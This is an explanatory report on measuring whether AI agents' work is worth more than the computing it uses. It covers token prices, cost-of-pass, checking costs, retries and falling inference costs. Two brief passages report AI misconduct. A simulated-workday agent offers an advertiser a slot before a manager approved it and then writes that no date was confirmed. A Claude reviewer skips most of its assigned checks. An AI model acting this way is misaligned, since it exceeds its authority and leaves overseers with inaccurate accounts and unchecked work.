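# Measuring when AI agents' work is worth more than the computing it uses, by type of task

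## What is compared and why it is tracked

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Running the agent costs money, mostly for computing. The value of the finished work can be estimated from what a person would charge to do it, or observed in what a customer pays for it. The value-to-cost ratio is this value divided by the cost of running the agent. A ratio of 5 means that each dollar spent yields five dollars' worth of accepted work, and a ratio below 1 means that the work costs more than it is worth. Companies use the ratio to decide which tasks to give to agents. Forecasters use it to judge when automation will arrive, and some AI researchers and economists watch it for signs that progress is about to speed up.

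### What the computing costs

A developer trains a language model on large amounts of text. Running the trained model to produce output is called inference. Customers usually pay for inference by the token, the unit of text that models read and write. A token is about four characters, or three quarters of an English word, according to *Pricing*, the price guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. A thousand-word memo is therefore roughly 1,300 tokens.

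Providers publish list prices per million tokens, with one rate for input (what the model reads) and a higher one for output (what it writes). Output costs more because the model generates it one token at a time. A third, much lower rate applies to cached input, which the provider has already processed and can reuse. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the late-2026 prices of one leading model: $8 per million input tokens, $40 per million output tokens and $0.20 per million tokens read from the cache. In OpenAI's *Flagship models*, GPT-6.2 Astra has the same input and output prices and a cached rate of $0.40, while the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol costs a quarter as much in every category. OpenAI calculates a bill by multiplying the tokens in each category by that category's rate and adding the results.

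The list prices shown to outside customers may be higher or lower than the provider's own cost of running the model, and many customers pay a different amount. Anthropic charges half price for work that can wait to be processed in a batch, negotiates discounts with large buyers, and charges 10% more for processing that stays within the United States. It also bills separately for some tools, such as web search at $10 per thousand searches.

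### Why an agent uses so many tokens

A chatbot can answer a question in a single pass, but an agent works in a loop. Software around the model, called a scaffold, gives it tools, memory and instructions and controls when it stops. In each round, the model reads the record of the work so far and chooses an action, such as opening a file or running a test. The scaffold carries out the action, adds the result to the record and sends the whole record back to the model.

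Agents are expensive because the model rereads the whole record in every round. If each round adds 2,000 tokens to the record, the model reads 2,000 tokens in the first round, 4,000 in the second and 60,000 in the thirtieth. Over thirty rounds it reads 930,000 tokens, although the final record is only 60,000 tokens long.

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured agents' token use on 500 software problems from SWE-bench Verified, a test set of reported issues in public code. Eight models attempted each problem four times, all using the same scaffold. On average, an attempt used about 3,500 times as many tokens as a single-round reasoning question about code, and about 1,200 times as many as a multi-turn chat about code. Input accounted for most of the difference. The models date from 2025, so the exact multiples have probably changed, but any agent that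 carries its full history forward will still use far more tokens than a chat, mostly as input.

The cost is also hard to predict. On the same problem, the most expensive of four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times the tokens of another. Accuracy rose only slightly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then levelled off. In the expensive runs, agents did more repeated viewing and editing of the same files. When Bai and colleagues asked the models to estimate their token use in advance, every model's estimate was too low.

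The same researchers wrote an example to show the models what an estimate should look like. The job is to repair a version-comparison function that many parts of a large codebase rely on. The example assumes 1,250,000 input tokens and 18,500 output tokens, which are illustrative figures, not measurements. The table shows what these tokens would cost at Claude Fable 5.2 rates, first with no caching and then assuming 90% of the input comes from the cache.

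| Item | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No caching** | | | |
| Input | 1,250,000 | $8.00 | $10.00 |
| Output | 18,500 | $40.00 | $0.74 |
| Total | | | $10.74 |
| **Nine tenths of input cached** | | | |
| Cached input | 1,125,000 | $0.20 | $0.23 |
| New input | 125,000 | $8.00 | $1.00 |
| Output | 18,500 | $40.00 | $0.74 |
| Total | | | $1.97 |

Caching removes more than four fifths of the cost. Providers also charge a premium for writing text into the cache, which would add about 25 cents here if Anthropic's usual surcharge of a quarter of the input price applies. The token count matters as much as caching. Anthropic illustrates its pricing with a one-hour coding session that uses only 50,000 input and 15,000 output tokens, which would cost $1.00 at Fable 5.2 rates without caching. Two plausible examples of a coding job thus differ more than tenfold in price before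 caching, which is a good reason to distrust any ratio based on assumed token counts.

### What the work is worth

One way to value an agent's work is to estimate what a person would be paid to do it. Erol, El and colleagues (2025) did this for several sets of test questions in *Cost-of-Pass*. For each set, they identified the qualifications an expert would need, then multiplied the time a typical problem would take by such an expert's hourly rate. They took these figures from the people who built the test where they could, and otherwise from related studies or market rates, such as the fees of specialised tutors. They also assumed that a qualified expert almost always answers correctly, which favours the human side of the comparison.

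METR (2026), a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do, describes the same kind of comparison in a survey of capability measures. The comparison divides what a human would spend to reach a given level of quality by what the agent spends to reach it. The ratio can change with the level chosen, so it means little unless that level is stated. For example, an agent may be fifty times cheaper than a person at producing a passable draft but unable to produce an excellent one at any price.

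The other way is to use the price a buyer pays for the result, such as the fee for a freelance project or the charge for each customer complaint resolved. This price comes from an actual sale, so nobody has to estimate hours or wages.

The two methods can give very different answers. Suppose the repair in the table would take a programmer two hours at $60 an hour. The ratio of that pay to the computing cost alone is about 11 without caching and about 61 with it. If a client would pay no more than $40 for the repair, the ratios fall to about 4 and 20. Valuing work at human pay can credit an agent with output that nobody would have bought. Using sale prices has a different weakness. If cheap agents drive down the going rate for a type of work, the ratio falls even though the agents do the work as well as before.

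Both values matter when deciding whether to automate a task. According to Erol and colleagues, adoption depends on whether the benefits of a task exceed the inference cost and whether that cost is lower than the cost of equivalent human labour. An agent that costs $100 for work a person would do for $500 passes the second test. If the result is worth only $50 to the business, the agent fails the first test, and the work is not worth doing at either price.

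Value and cost also don't rise closely together. Human pay follows the time a task takes a person, but Bai and colleagues found that this time is a weak predictor of how many tokens an agent uses. The rank correlation between the two was 0.32, where 1 would be perfect agreement. About 7% of the problems that experts rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour. A single ratio for "software" therefore averages over jobs with very different ratios of value to cost.

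All of this assumes that the agent's work is good enough to accept. The success rate is the share of attempts that meet the required standard. A low success rate raises the cost of each usable result. The expected cost of one correct result, called the cost-of-pass, is the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of success.

### Who tracks the comparison

Companies have the most immediate reason to track this, because their AI bills are growing. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta (2026) found that firms spent $1,358 per employee on AI in 2025 and expected to spend $2,068 in 2026. Across all private employees outside farming, the 2026 figure would total roughly $280 billion. *C-Suites Pivot from AI Adoption to Unlocking Value* (2026), a survey of US executives by the accounting and consulting firm EY, found that a majority of senior leaders were reconsidering their approach because of token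 costs.

Warnings about the cost of AI are useful, but they compare different things. Business Today (2026) quoted Bryan Catanzaro, a research executive at the chipmaker Nvidia, as saying that his team's computing costs were "far beyond the costs of the employees". The consultancy Bain & Company reports that in a few domains agents already cost more than offshore workers. Bain compares the cost of a task, while Catanzaro compares his team's total spending on computing and on employees. His comparison leaves out the value of what the computing produced, so it can't show whether the spending was worthwhile. A team could spend ten times its payroll on computing and still gain if the work was worth much more than that.

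Forecasters need the comparison because an agent that can do a job may still be too expensive to use. The best-known measure of what agents can do, the time horizon, does not include cost. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an agent succeeds half the time (or at some other stated rate). According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. They then fit a curve to the agent's chance of success as tasks get longer, and find where it crosses 50%.

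A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent runs. It also doesn't mean that an agent has an even chance on every two-hour task. In METR's example, a GPT-5 agent had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Paying for more attempts would help only with the mixed group. METR also warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current task set, which is beginning to run out of hard tasks.

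It is debatable how much considering cost improves such forecasts. In the draft essay *Expenditure on Agents*, METR researcher Cunningham (2026) argues that agents can usually either do a task for less than a person or not do it at all. If so, cost seldom delays automation, and the ratio for a given task would jump from zero to well above 1 once agents became capable of it. Bain's expensive domains look like exceptions, though Bain describes them as sparse.

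Another group is looking for early signs of a feedback loop, in which AI output pays for, or directly produces, more or better AI. METR (2026) could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities in its notes on the economics of AI that speeds up AI research. A ratio far above 1 on research tasks would probably appear before such an acceleration.

A high ratio is hard to interpret, however, because it can mean that an agent's returns run out early, as Cunningham shows in a short derivation. A firm that spends *E* on agents, receives work worth *V*, and wants to maximize *V* − *E* stops when the last dollar spent brings in exactly one dollar of value. At that point the ratio *V*/*E* equals 1/*ε*, where *ε* is the percentage by which value rises when spending rises by 1%. If *ε* is 0.5, the ratio is 2; if *ε* is 0.1, the ratio is 10. The agent with the higher ratio solves many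 problems cheaply but few more with extra spending, so the firm gets a lot for its money and has little reason to spend more. For the same reason, the share of a budget that goes to agents can be a poor guide to how much they contribute.

A rising ratio of value to computing cost could warn of rapid change in AI capability and in the economy only if it rose before the change happened, and by enough to stand out from ordinary price cuts and changes in which tasks people choose to measure. It may rise before the economy changes, because a wide gap between value and cost gives firms a motive to use more agents, and they may take months or years to act on it. It is more doubtful as a warning of advances in capability, because nobody can calculate the ratio for a task until agents can do that task, and by then the advance has already happened.

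## How to calculate the ratio

The simplest calculation starts from the cost-of-pass, which Erol and colleagues write as *v* = *C*/*R*, where *C* is the average cost of an attempt and *R* is its chance of success. If attempts succeed or fail independently, one success takes 1/*R* attempts on average, so an agent that costs $2 per attempt and succeeds a quarter of the time costs an average of $8 per success. If the agent never succeeds, the cost is infinite. Dividing the value of the result by *v* gives the inference-only ratio, in which computing is the only cost.

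A model that costs less per attempt can cost more per success. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), a test of long tasks that agents carry out by typing commands to a computer, the model Grok 4.5 cost about $11 per task and passed 28.3% of the tasks, or about $39 per pass. MiniMax M3 cost about $6 per task but passed 6.5%, or about $92 per pass.

### The cheapest option for each problem

A buyer can choose among many models, and can also hire a person. Erol and colleagues define the frontier cost-of-pass as the lowest cost-of-pass among all the options for a given problem, with a human expert as one of the options. Given their assumption that experts are almost always right, the expert's cost-of-pass is simply the expert's pay. Where no model can solve a problem, the frontier is the expert's price. Their procedure has five steps:

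1. Run each model on each problem several times, with the same prompt and settings, and record how often it succeeds.
2. Work out the average cost of an attempt from the tokens used, the price per token and any extra charges, such as fees for tools.
3. Divide the cost by the success rate for each model and problem.
4. Estimate what an expert would cost for each problem, and take the lowest figure among the models and the expert.
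5. Average these lowest figures over all the problems.

They applied this to ten models from May 2024 to February 2025, with eight attempts at each problem. The table shows the cost of a correct answer for a buyer who had one model and could fall back on an expert. The last column divides the expert's price by that cost.

| Questions | Expert alone | Best model plus expert | Best model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
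| Two-digit addition | $0.02 | $0.00005 | Llama-3.1-8B | about 420 |
| Grade-school word problems | $3.50 | $0.11 | o3-mini | 32 |
| Questions testing for social bias | $0.10 | $0.006 | GPT-4o | 16 |
| Graduate-level science | $58 | $8.07 | o1 | 7 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | $12 | $0.21 | DeepSeek-R1 | 57 |
| Harder competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | $20 | $2.03 | o3-mini | 10 |

These models are now old, but the pattern is still useful. On addition, nearly every model scored above 99%, so the cheapest one was the best value. On competition mathematics, the best value came from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and cost more per attempt. The frontier halved about every 2.6 months on MATH-500 and every 7.1 months on AIME. On the simpler and more factual questions, it mostly dropped with the first models and then levelled off. Asking a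 model three or four times and taking the most common answer did not lower the frontier on any set.

On the harder questions, most of the remaining cost was the expert's pay. Each attempt by o3-mini at an AIME problem cost about two cents, but the average cost per problem was $2.03. This implies that the model failed all eight attempts on about a tenth of the problems, which then went to an expert at $20 each. Cheaper tokens would hardly have lowered the average.

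Erol and colleagues also found that random guessing can score well on their measure. They had a small model guess at random on the graduate-level science questions, which are multiple choice. Its cost per correct answer was $0.0002, far below the $8.07 of the best model that wasn't guessing. The guesses would be useless to a buyer, who could not tell which ones were right. Dividing *C* by *R* leaves out the cost of finding the successes among the failures.

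### Adding the cost of checking

In most work, someone has to check the agent's result, and someone has to do the job if the agent fails. Let *c* be the cost of an attempt, *r* the cost of checking it, *p* the chance that it succeeds and *H* what a person would charge for the job. Suppose a firm tries the agent once, checks the result and pays a person to do the whole job if the result is bad. Its expected cost is *c* + *r* + (1 − *p*)*H*. Without the agent, it would pay *H*. The expected saving is the difference:

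saving = *pH* − *c* − *r*

The agent is worth trying when its success rate, *p*, is greater than the break-even rate, (*c* + *r*)/*H*. This method comes from *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test of professional office tasks. There, it reduced GPT-5's apparent cost advantage from 474-fold to 1.18-fold.

Suppose a person charges $120 for a job. Each attempt by the agent costs $4 in computing and $15 to check, and 40% of attempts succeed, so an attempt replaces $48 of human work on average. Dividing $48 by the $4 of computing gives an inference-only ratio of 12, and dividing it by the full $19 gives a full-cost ratio of about 2.5. The firm saves an average of $29 per job, and the break-even success rate is about 16%. The next table changes one number at a time.

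| Case | Inference-only ratio | Full-cost ratio | Saving per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 12 | 2.5 | $29.00 |
| Inference ten times cheaper | 120 | 3.1 | $32.60 |
| Checking at half the price | 12 | 4.2 | $36.50 |
| Success rate of 80% | 24 | 5.1 | $77.00 |

A tenfold fall in the price of inference multiplies the inference-only ratio by ten but barely changes the full-cost ratio, which would rise only to 3.2 even if inference were free. The inference-only ratio can therefore rise steeply for years while the firm's savings hardly change. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that this gap will widen as agents take on longer and more complex work, because the cost of automating a task is falling faster than the cost of verifying it.

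Checking also limits how high the ratio can go. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) points out that an assisted job can't take less time than the worker spends giving instructions, waiting and checking. In the example, even if the agent were free and never failed, the check would still cost $15, so the full-cost ratio could not exceed 8. Any paid time the worker spends on instructions or waiting belongs in *r* too.

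Checking time falls slowly as agents improve. Lijo models checking as a search in which the chance of having missed an error shrinks steadily as the worker keeps looking. In this model, a sensible worker saves the same number of minutes each time the error rate falls tenfold, until errors are so rare that checking is no longer worth the time. If an error takes an average of five minutes to find, ten minutes to repair and ten hours to deal with when missed, checking stops being worthwhile at an error rate of about 0.85%. To show with 95% confidence that an agent has reached that rate, someone would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors. Anyone who sets *r* to zero should have evidence of this kind.

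Some published ratios include in the cost the pay of the person who steps in after a failure. In the example, that means dividing the $120 by the firm's total expected cost of $91, which gives 1.3. Both versions equal 1 at the break-even success rate, but they can differ widely at other rates. GDPval's 1.18 is a ratio of total costs, so it isn't comparable to the 2.5.

The formula also assumes that a bad result is worthless. If a person can repair it for half the price of starting again, the saving rises from $29 to $65. The formula further assumes that the firm would otherwise have paid a person to do the job. If the result is worth only $40 to the firm, $40 replaces *H*, and an attempt that costs $19 produces $16 of value on average.

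### When another attempt pays

After a failure, the firm can run the agent again before turning to a person. If attempts are independent, each has a 40% chance of success, so retrying until the agent succeeds costs $19/0.4, or $47.50 per job on average. The full-cost ratio is still 2.5, but the saving rises from $29 to $72.50 per job because the agent now completes all the jobs instead of 40% of them.

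In practice, a failure is often a sign that the agent can't do the job. In the extreme case, if the agent always succeeds on 40% of jobs and never on the rest, every retry wastes $19. Another attempt is worth paying for only if its chance of success, given that the earlier ones failed, is above the break-even rate of 16%.

Tests with repeated runs show that attempts at the same task are far from independent. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) put agents through a simulated workday among colleagues played by other models. The best agent, GPT-6.2 Astra, passed 68.2% of single runs. If runs were independent, it would have passed about 97% of tasks at least once in three tries and about 32% all three times. It actually passed 84.0% at least once and 50.0% all three times. Two more tries therefore led to a pass in about half of the cases where a single run failed, compared with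 the nine tenths expected from independent runs.

The gain from retrying also differs from agent to agent. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), agents attempted each of 507 business tasks 20 times. GPT-6 Astra passed 58% of attempts and 47% of tasks on all 20, which would almost never happen if the attempts were independent. Most of its tasks were therefore either very likely to pass or very uncertain from the start. Kimi-K3 passed 94% of tasks at least once but only 18% every time, so retries would recover much more of its work. Some tasks fail even after repeated attempts. In *Bank-World* (2026), agents failed between five and eight of the 25 banking tasks on all eight attempts.

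Retries also need a reliable way to recognise success. A program that checks mathematical proofs can do this for almost nothing, but most work has no such test. When Barres and colleagues asked five models to grade runs without the detailed criteria for each task, four missed more than half of the failures. If a person has to do the grading, the $15 cost applies to every attempt.

Some failures can't be undone by running the task again. In one of the simulated workdays, the agent offered an advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager had approved it. The agent later wrote that no date was confirmed, but the advertiser already had the offer.

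### Errors that pass the check

The saving so far assumes that the check catches every bad result. Let *e* be the share of bad results that pass it, and *D* the damage each of them causes beyond the cost of redoing the work. The saving becomes:

saving = *pH* − *c* − *r* − (1 − *p*)*eD*

In the example, if one bad result in ten passes the check, six jobs in every hundred go out with an error. The $29 saving disappears once each error does about $483 of damage. Lijo calls this threshold the break-even defect cost and recommends publishing it, so that readers can compare it with what an error would cost them. Lijo counts only the errors beyond the number people make unaided.

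One of Lijo's cases is an experiment with management consultants on a task the researchers chose because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants who had the model and some training in prompting took 26.2 minutes on average, against 37.7 for those without it. That is a 30% gain if only time is measured, but the consultants with the model were right 60.0% of the time, against 84.5% for those without it. The assistance was worthwhile only if dealing with a wrong answer later would take less than about 47 minutes, which is not much longer than doing the whole task by hand.

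The size of *D* also determines whether checking is worthwhile. In the example, with one bad result in ten getting through, the firm should use the agent without checking if an error does less than about $28 of damage. Between $28 and $483 it should use the agent and check, and above $483 it should give the job to a person. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, show more generally that a slight difference in how well a worker detects errors can change the best choice completely. They add that the worker often bears the effort of checking while the employer bears the loss from errors, so a worker may rationally check too little.

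A low checking cost can therefore be a bad sign. Lijo had a Claude model review short briefs containing figures from company filings, and 30% of the drafts had a wrong figure. When the instructions gave the true error rate, no wrong figure got through. When they gave it as 3%, the model checked nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with an error. Someone measuring only *c* and *r* would have concluded that the instructions with the 3% rate were better.

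Retries make this problem worse, because each new attempt is another chance for a bad result to pass. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the check accepts every good result, the share of accepted results that are wrong is (1 − *p*)*e* / [*p* + (1 − *p*)*e*]. In the example this share is 13%, and further attempts never lower it. Accepting bad work also reduces the cost per accepted result from $47.50 to about $41, because the firm stops retrying sooner, and this makes the agent look cheaper.

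The 13% holds only if every job is equally hard. When Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra on chains of arithmetic, its error rate varied sharply from one point to another. On jobs where the agent is weaker than average, a larger share of the accepted work will be wrong.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the effect on programming problems. They let models retry until their code passed a basic set of tests, then ran a much more thorough set on the code that had passed. Weaker models had more false passes, meaning code that passed only the basic tests, and some of them could not match a stronger model's single attempt however many times they retried. When the researchers counted each hidden bug as a loss, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing was free. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) also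 found that weaker models had more false passes, on three sets of programming problems.

### What a measurer has to declare

Two people can calculate very different ratios from the same runs, so a published ratio needs a statement of the choices behind it.

One is the price of computing. *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026) distinguishes three versions: the actual bill, which includes the discount for cached input, the bill without that discount, and a bill that charges every model the same price per token. In the earlier software repair example, caching alone changed the cost more than fivefold.

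The wage affects an inference-only ratio much more than one that includes human work. When Erol and colleagues repeated their analysis with Indian pay, the expert's price for an AIME problem fell from $20 to $4.55. The cost with o3-mini also fell, from $2.03 to $0.49, because the expert who handled its failures cost less. The ratio therefore fell only from about 10 to about 9, whereas an inference-only ratio would have fallen by more than three quarters. Since no single wage is right, it is good practice to try several. *EULER* (2026), a study of AI in mathematical research, prices human review at $200 an hour and repeats the calculation at $100 and $400.

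The description of the agent should include its scaffold, since the same model can cost more and succeed less often in a different one. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a test of computer science research and development, treats each model and its scaffold as a single agent for this reason. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025), which tests whether agents can prove programs correct, shows how widely costs can vary. GPT-5 in a purpose-built scaffold proved 56% of the tasks at $0.52 each. Claude Opus 4.5 in a general coding scaffold spent more than $500 on one task and failed it. A spending cap would have stopped that run early, but a tight cap also stops runs that would have succeeded, so the success rate should be reported with the cap.

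Leaving out the cost of failures can change the result by an order of magnitude. *EnactToM* (2026) used an agent to write test problems and discarded most of them after quality checks. Generating one problem cost $0.74, but the cost per problem kept was $9.70.

The number of runs matters because the success rate is an estimate. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), researchers too often estimate it from a single run of each task and too rarely report how many runs they made. Suppose the 40% in the example came from four successes in ten independent attempts. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate would be about 12% to 74%. The full-cost ratio would then lie between 0.8 and 4.7, so the firm could not tell whether the agent was saving it money.

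## What inference costs and how fast the cost falls

A value-to-cost ratio goes out of date quickly because the cost of inference can change severalfold within a year. Published estimates of the annual change range from a 900-fold fall to an 18-fold rise, mainly because they measure different things. Some track the price per token, which is the provider's list price. Others track the cost of fixed performance, which is what a buyer pays to reach a given score with the cheapest model that can. Others track frontier spending, which is what a task costs on the newest and most capable models, whatever score they get.

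The best model's price per token, the cost of a given job, and the cost of frontier work can move in different directions at the same time. Suppose last year's best model did a job with a million tokens at $10 per million. This year a small model does the same job with a million tokens at $1 per million, while the new best model uses four million tokens on a harder job, still at $10 per million. The best model's price per token hasn't changed, but the cost of the old job has fallen from $10 to $1, and the cost of frontier work has risen from $10 to $40 per job.

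### Price per token

In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) collected 62 list prices for input tokens from seven developers between 2020 and 2026. Prices halved every 1.10 years among models that cost less than $0.50 per million tokens (a fall by a factor of about 1.9 per year) and every 1.55 years among those between $0.50 and $5 (a factor of about 1.6 per year). For more expensive models, the fitted curve explained only 3% of the variation, so Du found no usable trend.

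These rates understate what buyers gained because Du did not adjust them for quality. Gemini 2.0 Flash, at $0.10, beats the original GPT-4, at $30, on most tests. Du also sorted the models into tiers by price, so a cheap successor to an expensive model lands in a lower tier. This probably makes the price decline within each tier look slower than it was.

Du attributes the flagships' prices to reasoning models, which on average cost 31.5 times as much as others. That average covers only four quarters, in which the ratio ranged from 0.5 to 83. It was lowest in early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens for its R1 model and OpenAI charged $15 for o1. Du concludes that the high prices came from market power, arguing that DeepSeek could not have charged so little if reasoning were inherently expensive.

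The split between cheap and expensive models continued in 2026. The table gives list prices per million tokens. The last column uses them to calculate the cost of the earlier software repair, assuming that nine tenths of the input is cached and writing to the cache is free.

| Model | Price as of | Input | Cached input | Output | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | $10 | $1.00 | $50 | $3.30 |
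| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | $5 | $0.50 | $25 | $1.65 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | $10 | $0.25 | $50 | $2.46 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | $8 | $0.20 | $40 | $1.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | September 2026 | $4 | $0.40 | $20 | $1.32 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | $10 | $1.00 | $50 | $3.30 |
| GPT-6 Sol | September 2026 | $2 | $0.20 | $10 | $0.66 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | $8 | $0.40 | $40 | $2.19 |

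Prices for top models rose and then partly came back down. Fable 5 cost twice as much per token as Anthropic's Opus models, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reported, although Anthropic had charged more than double the Fable price for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra at two and a half times the price of GPT-5.6 Sol. In November, both companies cut the input and output prices of their top models by a fifth. OpenAI's smaller GPT-6 models, by contrast, cost half as much as the ones they replaced, according to Yotta Labs' *GPT-6 Astra Price* (2026), a vendor's price guide. The smallest, GPT-6 Luna, costs $0.10 for input and $0.50 for output.

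Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2, the price of cached input fell by 80% while the other prices fell by 20%, and the cost of the repair fell by 40%. Agents benefit most from cheaper cached input because they mainly reread old text. *GPT-6 Astra*, a profile by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, records 1.68 billion input tokens and 54.3 million output tokens for one run of the company's test suite, a ratio of 31 to 1. Many price comparisons assume a ratio of 3 to 1 and ignore caching, which gives an average price of $20 per million tokens for GPT-6 Astra. With the measured ratio and 90% of the input cached, the average is about $3.40.

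### The cost of fixed performance

In 2025, the research group Epoch AI published the best-known estimate of how fast a given ability gets cheaper. For each of six tests, Epoch AI took scores that had once been records, found each new model that matched a score at a lower price than any before it, and fitted a trend to those prices. The price fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test and the score, with a median of 50. When only data from after January 2024 was included, the median was 200.

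One of these trends tracks the price of matching GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. A model that scored at least as well cost $0.13 by May 2024 and $0.12 by December 2024, so nearly all of the fall came in the first fourteen months. Between the first and last of these prices, the price fell by a factor of about 27 per year, while the fitted trend gives a factor of 40.

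The 900-fold figure has a much weaker basis. It appears to be the trend for matching GPT-4o on the same questions, which is based on four prices over seven months, the minimum number Epoch AI's method allowed. Those prices fell from $7.50 to $0.12, a factor of about 62. The factor reaches roughly 900 only when the fitted trend is extended to a full year, beyond the observed prices.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, priced the whole test run instead of the token. They multiplied the tokens each model used on a test by the lowest token prices on offer, with price records from April 2024 to November 2025. They then fitted this equation:

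log(cost) = *a* + *b* · logit(score) + *d* · *t*

Here *t* is time, and logit(score) is the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. The coefficient *d* measures how the cost changes over time at a fixed score. The main estimates leave out any model that an earlier one beat on both score and cost. The next table shows the factor by which the cost fell each year.

| Test | Good-value models | 90% interval | Data points | All models |
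|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 5.3 | 2.4 to 11.5 | 53 | 3.8 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 11.7 | 5.3 to 25.9 | 42 | 7.0 |
| Software problems (SWE-bench Verified) | 4.7 | 0.7 to 32.2 | 13 | 1.6 |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise these results as a 5- to 10-fold fall in cost each year. Erol and colleagues found halving times for two sets of mathematics problems that are equivalent to falls of about 24-fold and 3-fold a year.

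The software result matters most for agents, and it is the least certain. A factor below 1 means the cost rose, so the 13 data points are compatible with no fall, or even with a rise of almost half each year. The researchers also applied current cache prices to older runs because they had no historical ones. Little direct evidence supports a forecast that assumes software work gets five times cheaper every year.

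The cost also falls faster for harder work. Among models in the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores, it fell 31-fold a year, compared with only 1.7-fold in the lowest band. The cost of an ability tends to fall quickly when models have only recently gained it, and has less room to fall once it is already low.

### Why the estimates differ

The two studies' results differ partly because of how they handle the number of tokens per answer. Epoch AI used price per token and left out reasoning models, whose long answers can make them expensive even when the price per token is low. Gundlach and colleagues included reasoning models and counted all their tokens. For the models Epoch AI did include, using price per token made less difference. When its researchers recalculated six of their trends using the cost of the whole test run, the largest change was from a 400-fold fall per year to a 200-fold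 fall.

Gundlach and colleagues also suggest that Epoch AI's longer period included unusually rapid early falls. This fits poorly with Epoch AI's finding that the falls were fastest after January 2024. A slowdown during 2025 is a more plausible explanation, because Epoch AI's data stop early that year. Du's index of the quality a dollar of tokens buys supports this explanation. It quadrupled during 2024 but rose by less than 4% during 2025, although it doesn't count any savings from shorter answers.

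Gundlach and colleagues also had almost ten times as many models per test, which makes it harder for one unusually cheap model to set the trend. This risk is greater when developers train a model to do well on a known test, because its score then overstates what it can do elsewhere.

The two groups now largely agree. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the cost of inference falls by a factor of "very roughly" 5 to 10 a year. According to a footnote, the 2025 analysis is not ideal evidence because it ignores reasoning models and is probably unusually vulnerable to training aimed at the tests. For agents, 5 to 10 is therefore a better starting point than 50.

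### What makes the cost fall

Gundlach and colleagues estimate how much of the fall in cost comes from hardware, algorithms and competition. They start with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Because many companies sell access to the same model, none can charge much more than it costs to run, so the price should follow technical progress fairly closely. Among good-value open-weight models, costs fell 4.6-fold a year on the science questions and 4.7-fold on the mathematics.

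Hardware of a given performance became about 30% cheaper each year, a factor of about 1.4. Dividing out this hardware gain leaves a factor of about 3.2 for science and 3.3 for mathematics. The researchers attribute this remainder to algorithms in a broad sense, including better training data, more efficient model designs and distillation (training a small model to imitate a large one).

They estimate the effect of competition by comparing closed models with open-weight ones. As a rough comparison, dividing the fall in cost for all good-value models by the fall for open-weight ones gives about 1.2 for science and 2.5 for mathematics. Multiplying the three factors gives the total, which for science is roughly 5.3 (3.2 × 1.4 × 1.2). The competition figure is the least reliable of the three because it includes the effects of any other differences between open and closed models, and the uncertainty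 in both trends is large compared with the gap between them.

Du attributes −0.9% of the fall to hardware and 103.7% to a residual, which Du interprets as better software and model design. The residual covers everything the analysis did not measure, including cuts in profit margins, so it cannot separate technical progress from competition. Du also says competition played a large role from May 2024, when DeepSeek entered the market at $0.14 per million tokens.

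Hardware improvements may help agents more than the general trend in hardware prices implies. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so newer chips seem especially well suited to running agents.

Shorter answers also cut costs. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. Its tokens were roughly three times as expensive, so tracking the price per token alone would show a rise, but the cost of reaching that score fell about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year.

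### Spending on the newest models

While the cost of fixed performance fell, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models on the same tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. The newest models were often larger, and they reasoned for longer. In an extreme case in late 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles.

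Some of the progress in test scores came from this extra spending. On the science questions, the odds of a right answer rose about 3.7-fold a year among good-value models, but about twofold at a constant cost per run. On the researchers' logarithmic scale, roughly half of the improvement was associated with higher spending. That share was much smaller in mathematics and software, perhaps because those abilities gained more from extra training, which doesn't directly raise the cost of each run.

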